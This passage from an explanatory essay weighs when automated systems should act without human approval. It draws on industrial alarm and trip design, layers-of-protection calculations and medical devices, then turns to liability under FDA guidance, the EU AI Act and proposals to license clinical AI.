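If the level rises twice as fast, the tank overflows after 5 minutes, just as the operator has worked out the cause and before anyone has set off for the valve. Training might save a minute or two, but the staff need to save four. To give them the full nine minutes they need, the alarm would have to sound when the level reaches 64%.

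Even in the slower case, operators may respond too late, because response times vary. If the whole response takes 9 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2, it will take more than 10 minutes about 31% of the time. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) therefore recommends that operators finish within half the time the process allows. It also recommends that they have more than 10 minutes for work in the field, or more than 5 if they can do everything from the control room. By those rules, the tank needs more than 20 minutes between alarm and overflow, so the alarm would have to sound below 60%.

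Four minutes is also a short time for diagnosis. Bridges allows 5 minutes in a simple unit and 10 in a complex one, and assumes that the operator has a troubleshooting guide. He cites estimates that operators in nuclear control rooms have a 90% chance of the right diagnosis after 10 minutes and 99% after 40. If the fault is new to everyone, he does not count the operator as protection. This is a problem for the argument for human authority, because human judgement is supposed to be most valuable when a fault is unfamiliar.

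Without an alarm, noticing the problem can take most of the available time. A field operator who makes rounds every four hours may not find a leak until nearly four hours after it starts, and a ward patient with a low early warning score can wait as long for the next check.

Engineers can gain time by lowering the alarm limit, filling the tank more slowly or fitting a valve that the operator can close from the control room. A lower limit leaves part of the tank unused and causes more alarms in normal operation. A predictive alarm could also give this tank's operators the extra 5 to 10 minutes that Honeywell reports for its assistant, provided they act on a forecast while the level still looks normal.

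### Layers of protection

In plants with serious hazards, the operator is one of several layers of protection, each of which should work if the one before it fails. On a tank, the control system should stop the filling at the normal level. If it fails, an alarm should prompt the operator to stop the filling, and if that fails too, the trip should stop it. The last layer is physical, such as a wall around the tank to contain a spill or, on a pressurised vessel, a relief valve that opens under the pressure itself.

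After a fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England, British regulators and companies formed the Process Safety Leadership Group. Its *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* works through the example of a 20-metre tank that fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The alarm is 28 cm below the top, which gives the operator five minutes to stop the flow before the level reaches the automatic trip. The trip is 8 cm below the top, which leaves it two minutes to stop the flow before the level reaches the top. A trip also needs time because the sensor, the logic and the valve each add a delay, as PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) explains.

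Engineers estimate the combined protection by multiplying failure probabilities. In an example from exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a plant loses its cooling water once every two years. The process design fails to prevent a dangerous release 1 time in 100, the operator fails 1 time in 5, the relief valve fails 7 times in 100, and the escaping material ignites 3 times in 10:

fires per year = 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.000021

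That is one fire in about 48,000 years. Without the operator, it would be one in about 9,500 years.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a tank's control system fails once in ten years, the alarm and operator fail 10% of the time, and the trip fails 1% of the time. If the alarm and operator fail independently of the trip, both layers fail in 0.1% of cases, and the tank overflows once in 10,000 years.

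Now suppose that a single level sensor feeds both the alarm and the trip, and that half of the trip's 1% comes from this sensor. When the sensor fails, both layers fail. The chance of losing both is then:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0955 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0055

The first term is the chance that the sensor fails, and the second is the chance that it works but the rest of both layers fails. The tank now overflows about once in 1,800 years, more than five times as often as before, although each layer is just as reliable. If the control system also uses that sensor, a single fault can start the overflow and disable both protections against it.

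In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at Buncefield and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the screen showed a steady level and the alarms that depended on the gauge stayed silent. A separate high-level switch should have warned the operators and shut off the flow, but it did not work. exida puts the loss at £1 billion. According to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, the investigators recommended that fuel sites prevent overfilling with a high-integrity system.

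### When an operator counts as a layer

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains how British inspectors treat an alarm that protects against a major accident. A company may claim that the alarm and operator together reduce the risk by a factor of up to 10, the reduction they provide if they fail 1 time in 10. If it claims more, the alarm and operator count as a safety instrumented system and must meet IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in process plants. The standard allows an operator to be part of the system.

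The standard grades these systems by safety integrity level, or SIL. SIL 1 covers risk reduction by a factor of 10 to 100, and SIL 2 a factor of 100 to 1,000. Even for a claim of SIL 1, the Process Safety Leadership Group wants a specialist to estimate the chance of human error in observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. The group rejects any claim of SIL 2 for a system that includes an operator's response.

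For any claim, the company should be able to show that:

- operators have written instructions for the response and practise it often;
- someone is always there to respond;
- the alarm has a high priority and stands out among other alarms;
- its sensor is separate from the cause of the problem and from the other layers;
- the operator acts through equipment that is also separate.

Bridges applies the same test of independence to people. If an operator's mistake caused the problem, that operator can't be counted on to correct it, because the tiredness or distraction that led to the mistake may still be there.

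Companies disagree about how much risk reduction to credit to an operator's response to an alarm. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some allow none and others allow a factor of 100. exida gives the operator a 90% chance of success if they are always watching, have training and clear indications, and have more than 20 minutes to respond. It gives 99% if operators have also drilled the response until it is automatic, which exida says few plants achieve, and 0% if any of the basic conditions is missing. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, in *How Much Risk Can Safety Alarms Reduce?*, think a factor of 100 is possible for alarms with their own display and a simple response, such as a horn that tells people to leave an area with toxic gas. But they say it may be right to claim no risk reduction if the operator already gets too many alarms.

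Drills can replace some of this judgement with data. If operators complete 29 drills in a row without a failure, a company can be 95% confident that they fail less than 10% of the time. To show that they fail less than 1% of the time, it would need 299. Bridges describes a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarms that need a human response, where drilling every operator once on every alarm would take 2,600 drills. Testing a random sample would take far fewer. Operators probably do better in drills than they would with real alarms, since people who know they are being tested are unlikely to be asleep or busy with another fault.

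The former HSE inspector who wrote Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* worked on the principle that safety from major hazards must not depend on a person's response to an alarm. Limits on how much risk reduction a company can claim for an operator's response have much the same effect. If a hazard's risk must be cut by a factor of 1,000 and the company claims a factor of 10 for the operator, other safeguards must provide the remaining factor of 100, usually through an automatic trip.

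### Why a trip is usually a simple rule

A tank's trip might follow one rule:

close the inlet valve when the level reaches 95%

An engineer can test an automatic shutoff by raising the signal to 95% and checking that the valve closes, and can estimate its reliability from the failure rates of its parts. A learned model is much harder to test. With ten inputs, each divided into only ten levels, there are 10 billion possible combinations, and often nobody has written down the right answer for each. Testing a random sample shows how the model behaves in conditions like those in the sample, but real emergencies are rare and may look different. Retraining changes the model, so earlier tests may no longer apply.

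The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to an international technical report, notes that established safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The report sorts AI into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and check it under the existing standards.
- Class II: they also need extra methods, such as further testing.
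- Class III: no known methods are enough to make it acceptable.

The class depends on how well engineers can check the model, not on how accurate it is. A soft sensor with three coefficients that engineers can compare with the physics of a column might fall into class I. A deep neural network is more likely to be in class II or III.

Standards bodies are now writing this distinction into their rules. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the current set of IEC 61511's parts, still contains the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment. But voting on the third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety equipment in many industries, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. A draft scope published by BSI,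 the British standards body, covers class I software, and class II software if it also meets a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software.

That specification is not finished either. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the part with examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the first part will also cover conventional safety functions that protect against mistakes by AI. The plants using Yokogawa's AI controllers already have this arrangement, since they kept their separate safety equipment.

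Regulators are especially wary of language models. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies in several other countries, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. The models have improved since then, but a plant would still need a way to show how often one fails in an emergency.

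A learned model can still make a plant safer without being part of the trip. If a predictive alarm helps operators solve problems early, the trip has to act less often. The plant should not count this benefit in its safety calculations unless it has checked the model to the same standard as its other layers of protection.

### What automatic action costs

A false trip shuts down a healthy plant, and exida says that lost production at an oil refinery can easily exceed $1 million an hour. That figure looks more like lost sales than lost profit, since a refinery that processes 300,000 barrels a day at $80 a barrel uses $1 million of crude an hour. Even so, a false trip can cost far more than an operator's time. Bridges sees avoiding false trips as an advantage of human response, because an operator can recognise a false alarm and keep the plant running.

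A shutdown also leads to a restart, when temperatures and flows change quickly and normal alarm limits may not apply. Operators sometimes have to bypass a trip until readings reach their usual range. A false trip can therefore expose a plant to a danger it would otherwise have avoided. The Texas City column, for example, overflowed during a start-up.

Engineers can reduce false trips by using several sensors. Suppose each sensor is stuck too high 2% of the time and stuck too low 2% of the time, and that the sensors fail independently. With one sensor, the trip acts falsely 2% of the time and cannot act another 2%. With two sensors that must both signal a trip, false trips fall to 0.04%, but the trip cannot act almost 4% of the time. With three sensors, any two of which can trigger the trip, both figures are about 0.12%, but the plant must buy and maintain two more sensors than it would with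 one.

False trips also tempt people to switch off the protection. Fialkowski and colleagues point out that false alarms make an operator less likely to respond, while false trips do not make a trip less likely to work. That is true of the equipment, but not of a plant where staff bypass a troublesome trip. If a trip fails 1% of the time when it is on, and staff bypass it 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is:

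0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

The trip is now about six times as likely to fail. Plants therefore need to record every bypass, have someone approve it and set a time by which it must end. Otherwise, if the shift changes during an upset, an operator may assume that a trip is working when it isn't.

### Hours for sepsis, seconds for the heart

The same calculation applies to a hospital ward. Suppose a nurse sees a sepsis alert after 20 minutes and takes 15 to assess the patient. A doctor arrives an hour later, and the first dose of antibiotics takes another 45 minutes, for a total of 2 hours 20 minutes. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines allow up to three hours for a patient who may have sepsis but is not in shock, so the staff are in time. For septic shock, the guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour, so the same response would be 80 minutes late.

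Cardiac arrest from ventricular fibrillation leaves no time for this kind of response. The heart quivers instead of pumping, and the patient loses consciousness within seconds. Without resuscitation, the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth every minute.

People at high risk can have an implantable defibrillator, a small device in the chest that monitors the heart's rhythm. When it detects a dangerous rhythm, it can try rapid pacing or give a shock, usually within half a minute. A doctor chooses the settings in advance, including how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device acts. Neither the doctor nor the patient approves each shock.

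Those settings matter because the device can mistake a harmless fast rhythm for a dangerous one and give a needless shock, which is painful and frightening. In 2012 the MADIT-RIT trial compared three settings in 1,500 patients. With conventional settings, which treated rhythms of 170 beats a minute or more after a few seconds, 20% of patients received inappropriate treatment. That fell to 4% when the device treated only rhythms of 200 beats a minute or more, and to 5% when it waited longer before acting, including a minute for rhythms between 170 and 199.

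Fewer patients also died with the 200-beat setting (3.2%) than with conventional settings (6.6%). Some fast rhythms stop on their own, so a device that acts as soon as it can may do more harm than one that waits when there is time.

Decisions in automated insulin delivery are less urgent but much more frequent. A sensor under the skin of a person with diabetes estimates glucose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and software adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. Spending two minutes on each reading would take a person 9.6 hours a day, and many readings come during sleep. In most systems the user still tells the software about meals, because insulin delivered after glucose starts to rise acts too slowly.

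The pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already given. Because a dose keeps working for hours, designers limit how much the software can deliver. These systems also have the same weakness as the tank with one sensor. If the glucose sensor reads too high, the software gives too much insulin, and the low-glucose alarm does not sound because it uses the same sensor. The independent checks are the person's symptoms and a finger-prick test, which are little help during sleep.

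### Authority that follows time and reversibility

These cases suggest that who has the authority to act can depend on how much time there is and how easily someone can undo the action. Suppose a system gives 100 alarms, of which 10 are real. If it acts on every alarm, it responds to all 10 emergencies but also takes 90 needless actions. A person who recognises every false alarm takes no needless actions but may reach some of the real emergencies too late.

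| Real emergencies the person reaches in time | Automatic action does less harm if a missed emergency is worse than a needless action by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90 |
| 5 of 10 | 18 |
| None | 9 |

The case for automatic action is stronger when people have less time to respond and when a needless action is easier to reverse. Closing a tank's inlet for ten minutes does little harm, so even a modest risk of overflow justifies closing it automatically. Needless surgery can do lasting harm, and a surgeon usually has time to decide.

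The principle gives no clear answer when time is short and a mistaken action is also dangerous. Some chemical reactors have a system that stops a runaway reaction by flooding the reactor with a substance, but this can ruin the batch and leave hazardous waste. If the sensors disagree and the operator has only two minutes, the short time is a reason to trigger the system automatically, but the damage it could do is a reason to wait. Engineers may do better to redesign the process so that it heats up more slowly.

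It is also hard to apply when nobody knows how much time there is. On a ward, a high score may come four hours or four days before a crisis. A hospital can still separate actions that are easy to undo from those that are not. Software could call the rapid response team if no nurse answers an alert within 15 minutes. An automatic dose of antibiotics would be harder to justify, because a patient with an unrecorded allergy could have a severe reaction before anyone arrived.

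## Responsibility, liability and the law

The fourth premise of the argument for human final authority is that someone must be answerable for the decision. Its defenders usually add that only a person can be answerable, but whether they are right depends on what that involves.

### Blame, compensation and explanation

Suppose a ward's software sends a correct sepsis alert. The nurse, who has already checked six false alerts that night, dismisses it, and the patient dies. The family may ask who was at fault, who will compensate them, and why nobody came.

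Fault is a question of moral responsibility. On the usual view, people deserve blame for a harm only if they could have known about it and prevented it. Most people would say software can't deserve blame, so if anyone does, it must be a person or an organisation.

Legal liability determines who must pay compensation, and it does not always require a guilty person. A court can make a hospital pay for an employee's negligence. Under strict liability, even a careful manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product. A company could therefore be liable for decisions that no person reviewed.

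The family also wants an explanation. A doctor who made the decision can say what they considered, but one who only approved a protocol for the software, as in the later stages of Utah's prescription pilots, can explain the protocol and may know nothing about the patient. A decision that nobody made at the time can still be easy to explain if people understand the rule and have a record of the readings. For example, when a tank's trip closes the inlet valve, the explanation is that the level reached 95%.

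The claim that only a person can be answerable is therefore most convincing about blame, and blame often falls on the wrong person.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

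One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the control system had signaled it to close. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident. It also found that poor training, unclear procedures and the control room's design had contributed to those actions.

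The Texas City explosion fits the same pattern. BP's investigators partly faulted the operators. In its 2007 report, the CSB added that the level gauge had shown the column emptying while it filled, that a second high-level alarm had not sounded, and that operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The CSB blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation".

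Early-warning software can make it easier to blame individual staff. Its log records who acknowledged an alert and when, but not what else was happening, such as a nurse helping another patient at the time.

One reply to Elish is to match responsibility to real control:

| Choice | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| How to train and test the model | The maker |
| Where to set the threshold, who gets the alerts, how many staff to have on duty | The hospital or plant |
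| How to respond to a particular alert | The nurse or operator, if they have enough time, information and authority |

This would spare the nurse in the example much of the blame, because managers chose a threshold that produced six false alerts in one night. She would still be responsible if she had time to look and chose not to.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called the responsibility gap. A system that learns from data may fail in a way that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen, so nobody deserves blame. But a company or hospital can still accept liability and investigate what happened, because neither requires anyone to be at fault.

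There is only weak evidence for one possible defence of human authority, that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. The fourth premise is a good reason to have an identifiable organisation behind every system and to hold people responsible for what they control, but it does not by itself justify involving a person in every decision.

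### Human review as a dividing line in US law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that leaves a health professional able to check its advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four criteria:

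1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous recording of the heart.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

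Software that fails any of these criteria is a medical device. Its maker must follow the FDA's quality rules and report problems, and may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it (Chen, 2026, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software*).

The fourth criterion concerns whether the maker intends people to be able to review the software's advice and gives them the information to do so. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, what data its developers used and how well it did in tests, along with a note of any missing patient information. Software could meet the criterion even if busy doctors accepted its advice without reading any of this, although the patient's safety depends on someone actually reviewing the advice.

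### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance. The old version generally required software to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption from device rules, even if only one option made sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

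Danzis and Dworkin (2026) point out in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* that the FDA has chosen not to enforce part of the law but has not changed its reading of it. A later administration could reverse that choice. The FDA also does not define when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate.

The FDA's 2022 guidance classed software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a medical device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA deleted this statement and now gives examples of scores it will not regulate. One uses blood pressure, smoking and other factors to predict a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events. The same software is still a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA does not say where the line falls between 24 hours and several years.

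The agency also moved its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. It argues that automation bias gets worse when people must act quickly, because they have no time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion. The move makes little practical difference, since such software was already a device under the 2022 guidance.

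*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions and that the FDA supports its concern about urgency with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. Newer experiments show that wrong advice misleads doctors, but they are weaker evidence that urgency makes this worse. The Pakistani trial, for example, could not test the effect of urgency because it gave all the doctors the same time limit.

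The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January. The passages that Gonzalez and Newberger quoted from the first version, including those on single recommendations and urgent decisions, are unchanged in the second. The agency does not seem to have published a list of the changes.

### Applying the criteria to a sepsis alert

Consider software that reads laboratory results and the vital signs that nurses take every four hours, and alerts a nurse when sepsis seems likely.

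| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Probably meets it | Occasional readings generally do not count as a pattern |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Test results and vital signs are medical information |
| 3. Supports a professional | Fails | The alert is a specific diagnostic output |
| 4. Independent review | Fails | The decision is urgent |

The FDA reaches the same conclusion in one of its examples, where software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional is a device. In another example, software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration fails all four criteria.

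The example of the 24-hour heart prediction suggests that a maker could not avoid regulation just by showing a coloured score, as CONCERN does, instead of sending an alert, because the decision is just as urgent. Most ward early-warning software is therefore probably a device under the guidance, while many drug-interaction warnings are not.

The guidance is not binding, however, and hundreds of hospitals installed the first Epic Sepsis Model, which the FDA had never reviewed.

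Under both the FDA's reasoning and the plant rules on operator response, a person counts as a safeguard only if they have enough time to judge the situation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. A human reviewer does not exempt a system from its rules. Instead, Article 14 requires makers to design every high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

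- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the hospital or company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Together, these rules cover most of what a person needs for real authority, although Article 14's list does not mention time. Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each action, so an automatic system can comply if people can monitor and stop it.

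Awareness of automation bias may be the least useful item on the list, because the training that Skitka and colleagues tested did not reduce omission errors.

A system can be high-risk under the Act because of the product it belongs to (Annex I) or because of its use (Annex III). The table shows how this applies to hospitals and plants.

| System | Route | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis software that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
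| Software that decides which emergency patients to treat first | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that acts as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that acts as a safety component of pressure equipment and needs an outside body's approval | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III does not list refineries or chemical works as such. A soft sensor that only helps an operator control a product's purity would probably not be high-risk.

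These dates come from an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates for the two groups. The rules for Annex III systems would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The EU postponed them so that technical standards and other support would be ready in time, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for Annex III systems, including human oversight, have not changed.

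SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats machinery as a special case, so different rules may apply to it. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to any of the hospital or plant systems in the table.

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a decision signed by a doctor might still count as solely automated if the doctor accepts whatever the software recommends, though the ruling did not concern health care.

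### Ignoring a correct alert or following a wrong one

In an American malpractice case, the patient must usually show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable clinician would have done in the same position, and that this caused the harm. Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this test to AI in a 2019 *JAMA* article and argued that doctors who give standard care are generally safe from liability, whatever the software recommends. Doctors who depart from standard care on its advice risk liability if the patient is harmed. This encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. As more hospitals adopt the software, the standard may change so that ignoring an alert is itself a breach.

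Several parties may be liable for the same harm:

| What happened | Clinician | Hospital | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician ignored a correct alert | If a reasonable clinician would have responded | For its employee's negligence, or if it swamped staff with false alerts | If poor design made the alert easy to miss |
| Clinician followed a wrong alert | If a reasonable clinician would have noticed the mistake | If it failed to test the software on its own patients | If the software was defective |
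| Software missed a sick patient | If the signs were obvious without it | If it cut routine checks because it had the software | If the software was defective |

Courts seem to have decided few cases about AI alerts, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with mock jurors. In a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, people judged doctors more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. They did not similarly favour doctors for rejecting advice to give unusual care. Bernstein and colleagues found in 2025 that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if AI had flagged it. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms weakened this effect.

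A court also sees an unrepresentative sample of alerts. In the earlier ward example, 16 of 114 alerts were true, and the nurse dismissed 80% of the false ones (about 78) and 10% of the true ones (1.6). If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless response, her dismissals avoided 78 needless responses and did as much harm as 32, so the ward was better off. But only the patients whose true alerts she dismissed have a reason to sue. A nurse who wants to avoid a lawsuit is therefore safest responding to every alert, even if this takes time from patients who need it more.

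Hospitals could reduce this pressure by recording how many alerts were false and accepting responsibility for the threshold that triggers them. New professional guidance may encourage them to do so. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in *JAMA*, discusses recommendations from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. Courts may use these recommendations to judge what reasonable care requires. A doctor could then argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the software, which might reduce or remove the doctor's liability. This would create difficulties for hospitals that could not afford the recommended checks.

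Software makers have been harder to sue in the United States, partly because a clinician stands between the software and the patient. The maker of a drug or prescription device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. Some suppliers of electronic records have also used contracts that pass liability to the hospital, as Koppel and Kreda described in *JAMA* in 2009. Having a person make the final decision can therefore protect the company that sells the software, much as Elish feared.

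This protection has limits. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), the family of a patient who suffered brain damage after surgery argued that a badly designed ordering screen had delayed the oxygen monitoring his surgeon wanted. A lower court ruled for Cerner, which made the software, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision and let the case continue.

The EU is making it easier to hold makers liable. Under a directive that covers products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker is strictly liable if a defect injures someone. When a case is too technical for the injured person to prove the defect, a court can sometimes presume it.

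### A licence for clinical AI

A standard of care written for doctors no longer fits well if software makes clinical decisions without a doctor's review. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, proposes licensing such software in somewhat the same way that states license doctors. Emanuel also co-wrote the *JAMA* essay arguing that AI alone will probably outperform doctors who use AI.

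Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of AI in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors:

1. The AI takes the US medical licensing exams and any relevant specialist exams, and must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It then works under supervision, with clinicians reviewing a set number of its cases.
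3. If it does well enough, it gets a licence for specific tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but need a clinician's approval to prescribe.
4. The licence lasts one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers, would run the system. Its decisions would bind the states, which could still regulate matters such as supervision. Hospitals and clinics using the AI would have to test it on their own patients, arrange for people to take over difficult cases, and report harm. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model as evidence that a supplier's own results are not enough.

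The supervised stage would matter more than the exams. Language models have scored well on medical licensing questions for years, and an exam cannot show whether a model would recognise a sick patient from an incomplete record. But supervision is slow if serious errors are rare. To be 95% confident that an AI makes a dangerous error in fewer than one case in 1,000, reviewers would need about 3,000 consecutive cases without one. If the developer then changed the model, those cases might no longer be good evidence.

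Doctors have a reason to be careful because losing a licence can end a career. That threat can't deter software, so any penalty has to fall on its developer or the hospital. A flaw in one widely used model could also affect thousands of patients before anyone noticed, far more than a single bad doctor sees.

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, proposed licensing AI in response to a bill in Congress that would let it prescribe without a person's approval. According to Penn LDI, their plan would make the clinician and institution liable when the AI had little autonomy, and the developer liable when it had more. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the proposal a clever thought experiment, but warned that it would be hard to define who is responsible and to make sure that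 regulators have enough expertise.

Some supporters of licensing have a commercial interest in it. GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that companies are lobbying for a single federal route to avoid dealing with each state separately. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would instead have states license clinical AI and give some protection from liability. Under the bill, regulation also must not protect the economic interests of human professionals. Bergman would rather states did not certify competence, because their standards could differ.

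The FDA is considering a related approach. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including whether to assess their competence in a way modelled on doctors' training (FDA, 2026). According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a device's risk rating would depend partly on how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. The FDA's paper changes no policy and does not address whether the agency already has the legal power to use this approach. Some legal experts doubt that its authority extends to devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

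### The company that runs the plant

Industrial safety law places responsibility first on the company. The EU's Seveso Directive, which covers sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, requires the "operator" to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. Here "operator" means the person or company that runs the site, not the employee at the console. American rules similarly require the employer to analyse hazards, train staff and review process changes before making them. Adding an AI adviser to a control room could count as such a change. British law also requires employees to take reasonable care, but this does not relieve the company of its own duties.

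Responsibility can also extend to suppliers. In 2010 an English court fined five companies over the Buncefield explosion, including those that ran the site and the pipeline, the firm that had supplied a faulty high-level switch, and the firm that had installed it. If the switch had been a predictive model, it would make sense to divide responsibility the same way. The supplier would answer for how the model worked, the installer for how it connected to the plant, and the operating company for relying on it.

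The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies applies this approach to AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It is advice rather than law, and sets out four principles for companies that run essential services:

- Understand how AI can fail, and train staff to work with it.
- Use AI only where there is a good reason to, and weigh the security risks.
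- Decide who is responsible for it, test it and keep checking it.
- Keep people in a position to oversee it, and make sure the plant stays safe if it fails.

The agencies say that people remain responsible for safety, and warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it. They also want companies to ask suppliers where their products contain AI, since a company can't oversee a model it doesn't know it has.

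Much of the agencies' advice concerns attackers, because connecting a model to a control system can give an intruder a way to reach the valves. They therefore favour designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no direct way back in. An early-warning model can work this way because it needs only the readings, and an operator can carry out any response. An AI controller such as Yokogawa's has to send settings back to the plant, so the company needs other ways to protect that connection.
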